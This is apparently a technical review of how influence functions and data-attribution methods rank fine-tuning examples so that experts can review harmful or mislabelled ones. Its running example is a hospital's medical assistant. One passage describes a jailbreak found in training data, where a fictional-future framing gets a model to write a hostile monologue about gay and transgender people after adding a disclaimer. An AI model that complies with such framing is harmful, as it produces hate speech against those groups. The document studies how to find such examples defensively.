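The 5 also changes from the most harmful point to the most helpful when the target changes from 1 to 5. The choice of target set therefore determines which faults the audit can find. Suppose the hospital builds its target set from 50 insulin questions with correct answers. The training answer with the mistaken diagnosis of aortic stenosis would probably score close to zero, because learning it hardly affects what the model says about insulin. No cardiologist would see it, however many top-ranked examples the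 hospital paid to have reviewed. It would probably rank much higher with a target set of questions about heart murmurs.

Averaging can hide a fault in the same way. If one target question in 100 concerns heart muscle disease, it contributes about 1% of the average gradient. Reddy and colleagues avoided a single average by sorting their unsafe answers into clusters and comparing each training example with the centre of each cluster. They tested no other target set, but they point out that a team building a medical assistant could use only the harmful answers labelled "Endangering Public Health". Koh and Liang used the narrowest target, a single wrong prediction, in their study of diabetic patients.

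Switching the target set from right answers to wrong ones also reverses the ranking. The suspect training examples are those that raise the loss on right answers or lower it on wrong ones, such as the unsafe answers Reddy and colleagues used.

Sometimes there is no reference answer to use as a target. Paulo and colleagues had their misaligned model answer each of 44 questions ten times and had an AI judge score the answers. Some questions were medical, including one about chest pressure and one about a child given adult ibuprofen. The researchers subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, so that good and bad answers counted in opposite directions and their shared features, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. A hospital could have clinicians score the answers instead, which would bring in expert judgement before anyone reads a training example.

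The target may not always need to match the fault closely. Paulo and colleagues divided their questions into safety, everyday advice and the model's worldview, and a ranking based on one kind of question worked reasonably well for the others. But they studied emergent misalignment, which by definition spreads across subjects. A false belief about one heart disease probably spreads much less, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on this result.

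### Why large models need shortcuts

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product of the inverse Hessian and the target gradient from random samples of the training data. They then need only one multiplication for each training example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the estimate often takes thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

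Neural networks also break the formula's assumption that training has reached a single best fit. A large network usually has many equally good fits, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related table that never has downward curvature, and to add a small constant, called damping, that guarantees an inverse.

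As a result, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the score approximates what would happen if the developers adjusted the finished model to fit one example better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. It no longer approximates the result of retraining from scratch. The score may be good enough for choosing which examples an expert should read, but it is a weaker basis for promising that deleting an example will fix a fault.

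### Gradient similarity

The crudest shortcut drops the Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives it from a single training step, which moves the parameters slightly against the gradient of the current training example. If the target's gradient points in a similar direction, the step also lowers the target loss. If it points the opposite way, the loss rises. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives the approximate size of the effect.

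TracIn, a method that Garima and colleagues introduced at Google, sums these products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Using several checkpoints matters because a model learns different things at different times. In a test with photographs, an early checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one exposed more of the mislabelled trucks.

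Without the Hessian, the score ignores how sharply the loss on the other training examples rises when the model's parameters change. Koh and Liang tested this omission on a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm. A hospital that used such a score might overlook a misleading heart case because it has the same diagnosis as the target case.

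TracIn also assumes that each training step is the gradient times a fixed step size. AdamW, the standard training procedure for language models, instead rescales every parameter's step using the history of earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected this mismatch in a related method, and the method's rankings came closer to the results of actual retraining in all four settings they tried. The remaining error grew with the learning rate (the step size). It also grew with the number of training steps still to come, which suggests that the estimate is least reliable for examples used early in training.

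Many users simplify the calculation further. Paulo and colleagues used only the final checkpoint and compared the directions of the gradients, ignoring their lengths, which keeps examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the list. This worked almost as well as a method with curvature for finding influential bad advice. Reddy and colleagues also dropped the curvature because they needed only a ranking. But a ranking can depend on curvature, as it did with the handwritten digits. In the tests on a small language model described next, leaving out curvature made the scores much worse at predicting the effect of retraining.

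### Approximate curvature and compressed gradients

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, uses a simplified Hessian. It treats each layer of the network separately, combining two small tables, one describing the signals that enter the layer and one describing the error signals at its output. It then corrects the curvature along the main directions. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million parameters, the exact curvature table would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs about three million.

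EK-FAC's drawback is that it ignores curvature that links one layer to another. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, also left out the attention layers, which relate words to one another. It scored only the layers that process each word separately. These hold most of the parameters, but according to the paper, leaving out attention probably misses some influence.

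EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute, but it doesn't reduce the work of computing the training gradients, which the software has to repeat for each new batch of target questions. Computing them only for examples that share words with the target would save time, but it would discard harmless-looking examples such as the cherry-tree problem.

The alternative is to compute the gradients once and store them. Storing them in full is impractical, because at two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and the hospital's 100,000 gradients would take up 1.4 petabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses them in two stages. It first shrinks each layer's gradient with a random projection, which mixes its many entries into far fewer while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then replaces the resulting table with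 two short lists whose product approximates it. Reddy and colleagues used this scheme to reduce each layer's table from 1,024 numbers to 64. *LoRIF* also keeps curvature, but only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most.

For the language model OLMo 3 7B, the two lists preserved only 31% to 39% of each projected gradient's squared size. Li and colleagues still found the loss worthwhile, because the space saved allows a larger projection, which improves the scores more than storing a smaller one in greater detail. On the small model where they compared EK-FAC with LoRIF, EK-FAC was more accurate but took 20 hours to score 487 target texts. LoRIF took from 3 seconds to 5 minutes, depending on its settings.

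In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a small separate model to imitate the rankings that gradients produce. The model scores examples 18 to 35 times as fast as the best gradient method they compared it with. But the score it imitates leaves out curvature, and the model's performance drops significantly on data unlike its training data, which is a serious weakness for an audit meant to find rare diseases.

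Developers with more time can use MAGIC, a method in the Bergson software that traces the effect of every example back through the whole training run. Its estimates come far closer to the results of actual retraining than those of the other methods Quirke and colleagues tested, but using it requires controlling the training run and saving its intermediate states. The researchers advise picking the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, and they suggest MAGIC itself for safety filtering that demands very high accuracy.

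### What the computing costs

Computing a gradient for every training example takes most of the time. It requires roughly as much computation as training on the whole set once, so scoring the original training data of a large model would take about as much computation as creating the model. A fine-tuning set is much smaller. Li and colleagues prepared 2.2 million examples for OLMo 3 7B in 68 to 72 hours on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, they prepared 3.8 million examples in 186 to 200 hours on two H200s.

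At those rates, the hospital's 100,000 answers would take a little over three hours on one processor with the smaller model, or about five hours on two with the larger. These figures assume the hospital cuts off long answers as Li and colleagues did, at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smaller model and 512 for the larger. Anything after the cut, such as a dose in the last paragraph, would not affect the score. Even with failed runs and an engineer's setup time, the computing is a small job compared with 2,000 expert judgements.

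The hospital can reduce the computation further. Reddy and colleagues kept their scoring to about an hour by using a stand-in model with 0.6 billion parameters and only its last four blocks of layers. If the hospital fine-tunes with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, it needs gradients only for the additional ones. The software is also improving. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 processors, at 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing package on average.

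Once the gradients are stored, scoring another target set takes little time. Li and colleagues took between 36 seconds and 8 minutes to score 1,000 new target texts against all 2.2 million examples. The hospital could therefore run separate rankings for insulin, heart murmurs and drug interactions in one afternoon, which is the best protection against a target set that is too narrow. The stored gradients belong to one version of the model, so the hospital would have to recompute them after retraining.

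### Who can run the calculation

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, so it can't be done through an online service that returns only text. The influence calculation also requires the training examples, and TracIn in its full form requires the checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that only the final versions of open models such as Llama and Qwen are available, so users can apply methods that rely on checkpoints only to their own fine-tuning.

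A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own computers can score its own 100,000 answers. It usually cannot trace a mistake back to the model's original training data, which is public for only a few models, such as OLMo and Apertus. A hospital that fine-tunes a commercial model through an online service has the answers but not the parameters, so it depends on the provider to offer scoring. Regulators, academic researchers and patients' groups typically have neither the answers nor the parameters.

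An auditor who has the data but not the parameters can compute scores on a different model, though the scores may not carry over. Reddy and colleagues found that they did. They computed the scores behind SafeTulu on a small Qwen model, and the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo. Paulo and colleagues got weaker results. For bad car advice, the rankings from different models mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering with another model's scores still worked to some extent, but less well than filtering with the model's own.

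The two studies also had different requirements for the ranking. Removing a fifth of a training set only requires the harmful examples to rank in the top fifth, but an expert review of 2,000 answers out of 100,000 requires them to rank in the top 2%. A stand-in model is more likely to fail at that. An outside auditor would do better to have the developer run the calculation on the real model, as long as the auditor chooses the target set. A developer who chose the target set could comply by using 50 questions about insulin, which would leave the heart error near the bottom of the list.

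## How well influence scores find bad examples

Paying experts to review the examples top-ranked by influence is worthwhile for the hospital only if they find more bad answers than they would in the same number of random examples. Researchers usually test this by deliberately mislabeling some examples, so they know which ones are wrong. In a few experiments, people have instead checked the top-ranked examples in unaltered data.

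### Planted wrong labels

Later experiments followed a design that Koh and Liang used in 2017. They took 4,147 e-mails labelled as spam or legitimate, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and ranked all the e-mails by self-influence. A program that had the correct labels then worked down the list and fixed each flipped one. Over 40 repetitions, this repaired the data faster than checking e-mails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst. Because the program already had the correct labels, the experiment did not test how human reviewers would handle borderline e-mails.

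Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, repeated the exercise with about 6,000 images of handwritten digits, a tenth of which they had relabelled at random. The top 20% of the list contained over 80% of the wrong labels, so nearly four in ten of those images were mislabelled, compared with about one in ten overall. These figures are for a closely related score, but the influence score itself did about as well. However, 20% of the hospital's training set is 20,000 answers, ten times its review budget.

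Results can be even better when the task is very simple. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* trained a small network to tell 4s from 9s after relabelling a fifth of the 9s as 4s. It then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network got wrong. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and only 0.4% of the others, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. The researchers could tell where to put the cut-off because they knew which labels had been flipped, which an auditor would not know.

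They then tried chest X-rays, where the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. They flipped 20% of the positive labels to negative. Flipped scans again tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled scans scored high too. All ten of the most harmful training images for one misclassified digit had flipped labels, compared with only three of the ten for one misclassified scan.

Finding three flipped scans among the ten ranked highest is weak evidence that influence scores detect mislabelled examples. The researchers flipped only positive labels and the two classes were roughly balanced, so about a tenth of all the scans were mislabelled. Ten scans drawn at random would therefore include three or more flipped ones about 7% of the time. The paper mentions that some of the other high-ranked scans had odd patterns or artefacts, but it doesn't describe a radiologist examining them. A few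 of these may have been mislabelled before the experiment began.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the poorer result. The model may not have learned the scans well, and they computed the curvature for only the network's last layer, so they propose including more layers. The study cannot separate the two explanations, so a hospital can't tell from it whether a more careful calculation would fix the problem or whether X-rays are harder than digits.

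### From planted to real mistakes

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, ran both kinds of test on the same public collection of preference pairs from Anthropic. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, then use its scores of a chatbot's answers to train the chatbot. If the people marking the pairs habitually choose the longer or more flattering answer, the chatbot learns to be long-winded or to flatter.

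For the planted test, the researchers took 15,000 pairs and flipped 6.56% of the marks to favour the longer answer. In a separate set, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. They measured detection with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while other statistical methods reached about 0.6 at best.

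Even with an AUC of 0.80, a reviewer would have to accept false alarms on about a third of the correct pairs to catch 80% of the length flips. The reviewer would read some 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and one in seven of those 5,500 would be wrong. For flattery, catching the same share would require reading more than half the collection, and only about one in sixteen of the pairs read would be wrong.

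Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did worse than the influence scores. At the same false-alarm rate, GPT-4o caught about 5 percentage points fewer of the length flips and 15 points fewer of the flattery flips. Both judges date from 2024, so newer models may have closed the gap, especially on length flips.

The more realistic test used the original marks. Min and colleagues took the 100 untouched pairs with the most harmful scores and another 100 pairs at random. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which one the original mark favoured. The paper mentions no subject specialists. A pair counted as mislabelled if the annotators preferred the answer that the original mark had rejected.

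| Fault sought | Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Preference for length | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Preference for flattery | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Preference for flattery | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best direct evidence here that an influence ranking can help reviewers find real mistakes faster. For length, the annotators found 3.6 times as many mislabelled pairs as they would have by reading pairs at random. For flattery, they found only 1.7 times as many, mainly because a third of the random pairs were mislabelled.

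Some of the mistakes are obvious. One user asked whom to call when locked out of a car, and the original label favoured a long answer about using a car-sharing app to get a jump-start over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Min and colleagues found that the favoured answers in the top 100 for length often contained factual errors that the rejected ones avoided. Hospitals have good reason to fear the same fault, since a long, confident medical answer can easily look more helpful than a short, correct one.

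But "mislabelled" means only that the new annotators disagreed with the old ones. The length ranking is designed to pick out pairs in which someone preferred a long answer. If the four new annotators liked brevity more than their predecessors did, they would reverse many of those choices even where neither answer was wrong. The top 100 is also only 0.7% of the 15,000 pairs. The hospital's 2,000 judgements would cover 2% of its set, and mistakes are probably less common further down the list.

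### Why planted errors are easier to find

A randomly flipped label tends to have high self-influence because it contradicts the examples around it. But real mistakes are often consistent with each other. Clinicians who trained under the same outdated guideline will make the same error throughout their answers, so no single wrong answer stands out.

Randomly flipped labels are as likely to be on easy cases as on hard ones, and a wrong label on an easy case is obvious. People make more of their mistakes on hard cases, such as a faint shadow at the edge of a lung. Correctly labelled hard cases also get high influence scores, so the ranking mixes them with the mislabelled ones.

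Researchers who plant a fault know what to look for, which may be their biggest advantage. Min and colleagues were looking for a preference for length, so they could build a target set of pairs in which the better answer was short. When the better answer was long instead, the AUC fell to 0.20, far worse than guessing, so most of the flipped pairs ranked near the bottom. A target set of short, good answers from a different collection, with different kinds of questions, gave 0.62. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with the data could easily choose an equally unsuitable target set.

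The size of the target set mattered much less. About 50 pairs were enough for nearly the full effect on length, and about 100 on flattery. A specialist could therefore build a usable target set in a few days, provided they have guessed the fault correctly and draw the questions from the same kind of material as the training set.

Planted errors are also usually common. The experiments above spoiled between 4% and about 10% of the labels. Suppose only 1% of the hospital's answers are wrong, and its ranking works as well as the one for length. Clinicians would have to read about 34,000 answers to catch 800 of the 1,000 wrong ones, which is more than 40 for each error found.

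Nobody has cleanly measured how much these differences matter. Min and colleagues come closest, but they assessed planted errors across the whole ranking and real errors only in the top 100, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### A harmful answer that a similarity search missed

Wrong labels are a convenient test because an example either has one or doesn't. A safety audit also has to find answers that teach a bad habit, and there is seldom a list of those to check the results against. To find such a case in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3 7B, Li and colleagues searched for training examples that two gradient-based methods, their own LoRIF and the older LoGRA, both ranked first for many different questions. They excluded any that were also retrieved by a similarity search, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients.

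One example they found was a jailbreak, a request disguised to get around a model's safety training. The user asks for a hostile monologue about gay and transgender people, supposedly to document a character's views in a distant future where such speech is acceptable. The answer contains reasoning about the risks and a disclaimer, followed by the monologue.

The questions that led to this example did not resemble it. They were about the psychological effects of verbal abuse, a legal case about negligence, and inappropriate behaviour within a family. For these questions, the similarity search returned texts on the same subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the jailbreak to notice a danger, add a disclaimer and comply anyway. A reviewer who searched the training data for texts about verbal abuse would not have found the jailbreak.

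The researchers found this striking example by looking for a case where the similarity search failed. They did not count how often the similarity search finds a harmful example that gradients miss. They recommend replacing such answers with refusals and testing the model again, but they report no retraining that shows whether this one example caused the habit.

A comparison of LoRIF with a similarity search provides broader evidence that resemblance and influence differ. Influence was checked quickly by training the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measuring how much more probable its original answer became. LoRIF's examples scored 0.99 on this measure and the similarity search's scored 0.14. Yet an AI judge rated the top result from the similarity search almost as relevant to the question as LoRIF's, with average scores of 2.83 out of 5 for the search and 3.04 for LoRIF.

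Reviewers can also expect some top-ranked examples to seem unrelated to the question. The judge rated LoRIF's top example completely irrelevant for 18% of 1,000 questions, and LoGRA's for 32%. LoGRA's top example for a question about an advanced topic in algebra was a polite refusal to look up Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password. Such an example may have a real effect that isn't visible in the text, or its score may be wrong, and a clinician cannot tell which by reading it.

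### What the top of a ranking contains

Researchers need cases where they know which training examples taught the model something to tell a hidden effect from a bad score. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created such cases by training small language models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without any sentence that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They then took the test sentences that the models got right only when trained on the full collection. If influence scores work as hoped, the removed sentences should rank highest for those tests.

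The share of top-ranked training examples that were relevant depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences showed the right pattern. For questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, the highest share was 51%. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the share was at most 35%.

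Most of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the test more loosely. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". When the model trained on Wikipedia was tested on facts, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. They probably ranked high because the method corrects for the length of the gradient, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

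The weak result for facts is a concern for the hospital because its mistaken diagnosis of aortic stenosis is a factual error. If the pattern carried over, most of the ten top-ranked answers a cardiologist read about a heart murmur would merely mention one of the diseases and contain nothing to correct. The pattern may not carry over fully, because Sindlinger and colleagues studied models learning a language from scratch, while a fine-tuned medical model learns from fewer and more focused texts. Their study also used one training run for each setting, and its largest model had a few hundred million parameters.

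An ordinary keyword search sometimes did better. It ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. For "The boy hurt himself", all of its top ten sentences had the right pattern, and for sentences like "Which girls ran?" it matched the best influence method. It did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. Since a keyword search takes very little compute, the hospital should run one for "aortic stenosis" before computing any gradients. The search would miss the jailbreak and any error phrased in unexpected words.

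Sindlinger and colleagues got these figures by comparing two influence scores for each training sentence, one on the correct test sentence and one on a nearly identical wrong one. Ranking by the score on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for some patterns, but not for "himself" or "anymore". A hospital can compare two scores in the same way whenever it knows the right answer. For the heart murmur, it would compare each training answer's influence on "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" with its influence on "aortic stenosis", so that any influence a training answer has just because it is about hearts largely cancels out.

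### Different methods, different lists

Influence scores can be calculated in many ways, and which examples a clinician reviews depends on the method the developers choose. Sindlinger and colleagues tried three methods, and simple gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature, was consistently the weakest. Of the two that use curvature, K-FAC, a slightly simpler form of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

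*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured how much the rankings from different methods differ. The study fine-tuned 35 language models and used 12 methods to score 1,000 training examples for each. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, on the model's internal states, on a separate model that represents the meaning of texts, or on shared words. Rankings from different families agreed little. Even within the gradient family, the full ranking from simple gradient similarity barely correlated with the one from a method that uses a Hessian.

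They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Simple gradient similarity and the Hessian method did well, which seems to contradict the lack of correlation. This is probably because the test fits a separate rule for every question and allows the rule to reverse the order, so even a completely reversed ranking would get a perfect score. Both results could hold if the methods order the examples similarly for some questions and almost oppositely for others. If so, a clinician using the wrong method would sometimes get the most helpful answers instead of the most damaging ones.

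Schoenegger and Roth read their results more favourably, as a sign that methods can agree on the relative importance of examples without agreeing on the whole ranking. But even that agreement was poor on a general collection of instructions and answers, a setting that matters here. Scores from one form of gradient similarity predicted which of two examples the Hessian method would rank higher only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

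The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so its results don't show which list a hospital should trust. They do show that the set of "most influential examples" is well defined only once the method is specified. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An outside auditor who lets the developer choose the method takes the same risk as one who lets the developer choose the target set.

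A safeguard that takes little work would be to plant a few dozen known errors of the kind the hospital fears, score the data with two or three methods, and see which one ranks those errors highest. Every method looks better on planted errors than on real ones, but a method that can't find even the planted ones is not worth using.

### Whether a score predicts the effect of removal

For a neural network, an influence score does not approximate the effect of deleting an example and retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues trained five image networks, then deleted 20 random examples from each training set, one at a time, and retrained from scratch after each deletion. The rank correlation between the scores and the actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, no better than chance.

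The scores correlated with the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between the scores and retraining to the damping, the many possible solutions a network can reach, and the fact that training stops early. Errors in the formula's arithmetic were much smaller.

Newer evidence is less bleak. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 1,024 texts, then retrained it without each of 50 texts in turn. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds, 2,550 training runs in all, to cancel out most of the chance differences between runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removing the texts. Roughly speaking, given two texts, such a score would pick the one whose removal does more damage a little under two-thirds of the time.

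Noise may explain part of the gap between the two studies, because deleting one image among thousands has a tiny effect and Bae and colleagues did not average over repeated runs. The studies also used different models and methods, so their results are only roughly comparable.

The detection results still hold because they don't depend on the scores predicting the effects of retraining. Bae and colleagues make the same point, noting that the scores found most of the mislabeled digits even though they could not predict the effect of deleting an image.

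### Harm spread over many examples

Ranking examples individually works best when a few of them cause most of the errors. Suppose 300 of the hospital's answers repeat the same outdated insulin dose. Deleting one would have almost no effect, because the model would still learn the dose from the other 299. A single bizarre answer about insulin could therefore rank above all 300, even though together they may be the whole cause of the error.

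In one experiment, Li and colleagues ranked 232,585 blocks of text by their influence on a test passage, removed those with the most harmful scores, and retrained GPT-2. They did this for ten passages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. Removing the worst 128 blocks lowered perplexity by only 0.07 on average. Removing the worst 1% lowered it by 0.68, the worst 10% by 2.65, and the worst 25% by 4.25.

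Each of the worst 128 blocks did about eight times as much harm as the average block in the worst quarter, so the ranking was informative. But the worst 1% accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement from removing the worst quarter, so a reviewer who read only that 1% would have missed most of the harm.

The researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a smaller training set also meant fewer training steps, which may explain part of the change. "Harmful" here means only that a text made the model worse at predicting one passage. The bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues are closer to a safety problem and support the same conclusion, since even the least influential advice caused some misalignment.

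Adding up the influence scores of a suspicious group of examples is of limited help. Bae and colleagues found that the formula's error rises sharply as more examples are removed at once.

Reviewers can also look for what the high-scoring examples have in common instead of judging each one. Min and colleagues tried this with two simulated annotators, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both had access to the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and length, but weighed them differently. Bob labelled 8,218 preference pairs and Alice 432. Bob's poor judgement affected the whole dataset, so correcting a hundred of his labels would have done little.

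The researchers scored each of Bob's pairs by its influence on the model's errors on Alice's pairs, then split Bob's pairs at the median score. They used software to identify which qualities distinguished the harmful half from the helpful half, and adjusted Bob's weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and about 50 of her pairs were enough for a good result. The experiment gave Alice and Bob the same ratings, whereas real specialists and non-specialists would often disagree about whether an answer is correct.

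## How examples are selected and sent to reviewers

The hospital now has 100,000 answers ranked by influence and a budget of 2,000 expert judgements. If it sent reviewers the answers at the top of the list, many of those answers would be correct, and a cardiologist might receive forty nearly identical questions about insulin, which is outside their specialty.

### What the budget buys

A budget of 2,000 judgements covers fewer than 2,000 answers. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022), reviewers label an example one after another until one label has a majority, with the existing label counted as a vote. One new judgement is enough to confirm a correct label, but overturning a wrong one takes at least two. The hospital could therefore correct at most 1,000 answers.

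Reviewers should use some of their judgements to check the target set before anyone scores the training data. If a target answer gives the wrong insulin dose, the training answers that look most harmful will be the ones with the right dose. Bernhardt and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two image models on test data with 40% wrong labels. The models' true accuracies were 69.9% and 65.8%, but on the faulty labels the better model scored slightly lower, 45.9% against 46.5%. After simulated reviewers relabelled the most doubtful tenth of the test images, the two models were level. After they had relabelled a fifth, the better model led by 0.6 points.

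Bernhardt and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the evaluation data to an acceptable level before working on the training data. The hospital can do this with 100 judgements, if two clinicians each check all 50 answers in a target set.

### Influence, doubt and harm

Influence alone is a poor guide to whether an example is wrong, as the experiment with flipped chest X-ray labels showed. A review queue therefore also needs an estimate of how doubtful the example is, based on signals such as an AI judge's objection or a low probability that a model gives to the existing label. It needs a measure of how badly a patient could be hurt if the model repeated the answer, too.

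The simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply influence by the chance of error and the severity of harm, then divide by the number of judgements the case will probably take. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Influence | Chance it is wrong | Harm | Judgements needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error about sunscreen | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Disputed insulin dose | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.0 |
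| Textbook answer on heart failure | 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 |

The insulin dose comes first, although it is less likely to be wrong than the sunscreen advice and takes twice as many judgements. This ranking depends on someone deciding that an insulin error is ten times as bad as a sunscreen error, which is a medical and moral decision that software cannot make for the hospital. No published audit appears to have tested a score of this kind. If the software wrongly classes an answer as correct, the estimated chance of error is close to zero, and reviewers are unlikely to see the answer however influential it is. The hospital should therefore reserve part of the queue for the most influential answers, whatever their estimated chance of error.

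*CHEF* (Wu, Weimer and Davidson, 2021) includes the possible correction in the influence score. For each example with an uncertain label, the software estimates how much the error on a small trusted set would fall if a reviewer replaced the label with each of the alternatives. It ranks the examples by their largest possible improvement and suggests a label for each. This score suits an audit better than the ordinary one, because a reviewer who finds a wrong diagnosis will usually want to correct it rather than change the example's weight.

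The evidence for Wu and colleagues' ranking is thin. They cleaned 100 labels in each of three medical image collections with between 31,000 and 78,000 training images, using simulated annotators who were each wrong 5% of the time. They measured the results with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On the X-ray collection CheXpert, F1 rose from 0.5244 to 0.5286 with their ranking and to 0.5246 with the ordinary influence score. On photographs of the retina, cleaning guided by the ordinary influence score left the model slightly worse than no cleaning. Correcting 100 labels among tens of thousands should have little effect, and the starting labels were random, so these results hint at which ranking is better but don't show how much a hospital would gain.

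To save money, Wu and colleagues also counted the software's suggested label as one of three votes. When they used the suggestions alone, with no annotators, the models did at least as well. But on CheXpert only 79 of the 100 suggestions matched the reference labels, whereas a majority of three annotators with 5% error rates would match about 99. An automatic tool produced those reference labels, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the reference labels themselves. Still, a label can evidently improve the score on a trusted set without being correct, so a hospital that wants correct labels should keep the suggestion out of the vote.

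The ranking also becomes less accurate as reviewers work through it, because each score describes the effect of one change while everything else stays the same. Wu and colleagues retrained and rescored after every ten corrections instead of after all 100, but the benefits were small and inconsistent. Rescoring after every 200 judgements would be enough for the hospital. The stronger reason to work in batches is that the first 200 judgements show whether reviewers are finding errors in the queue at all, while there is still money left to change it.

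### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, have worked out the doubt part of the queue in the most detail. Their method, active label cleaning, ranks examples by

priority = cross-entropy − entropy

Both terms come from the probabilities that a trained model gives the possible labels. Cross-entropy measures how strongly the model's prediction contradicts the existing label. For an example with one label, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is the sum of −q ln q over all possible labels, where q is the probability the model gives each one. A high priority therefore means that the model gives the existing label a low probability and another label a high one.

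Suppose three chest X-rays carry the label "normal", and the model distinguishes only normal from abnormal.

| Probability the model gives "normal" | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.199 | 2.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.673 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | −0.15 |

A radiologist would read the top X-ray first. The middle one is a borderline case, with the model giving its label a probability slightly below one half, and the bottom one is probably labeled correctly.

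Cross-entropy alone would have put these three in the same order. With two classes and one existing label, the priority simplifies to (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p), which, like cross-entropy, falls as p rises, until p reaches about 0.78. Every X-ray whose label differs from the model's prediction therefore keeps its cross-entropy ranking. Bernhardt and colleagues noticed that the entropy term had less effect on their X-rays, suspected that the two-class labels were the reason, and left the term out of that simulation.

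Entropy matters when there are more labels to choose from. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to ten diagnoses, with 0.05 for the existing one. If it gives the other 0.95 to a single alternative, the priority is again 2.80. If it spreads the 0.95 evenly over all nine alternatives, the priority is only 0.71, because the model is very uncertain about the right diagnosis and reviewers may not agree on one either.

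To test the ranking, the researchers used 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had reviewed for signs of pneumonia. They gave each X-ray a second, less reliable label, based mostly on what software had extracted from the original reports. About 12.6% of these labels contradicted the radiologists. The researchers had deliberately flipped more than a third of the wrong labels, but the rest were real disagreements between the software and the radiologists. This makes the test more realistic than flipping labels at random.

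A program, not a radiologist, relabelled the cases in the experiment. It drew each new label from probabilities based on the radiologists' earlier annotations, so the simulated reader was always right on easy cases and right about two times in three on hard ones. When the simplest model ranked the cases, it took a third as many new labels as random selection to make 90% of the labels correct. The main result is that the method corrects labels up to four times as effectively as random selection.

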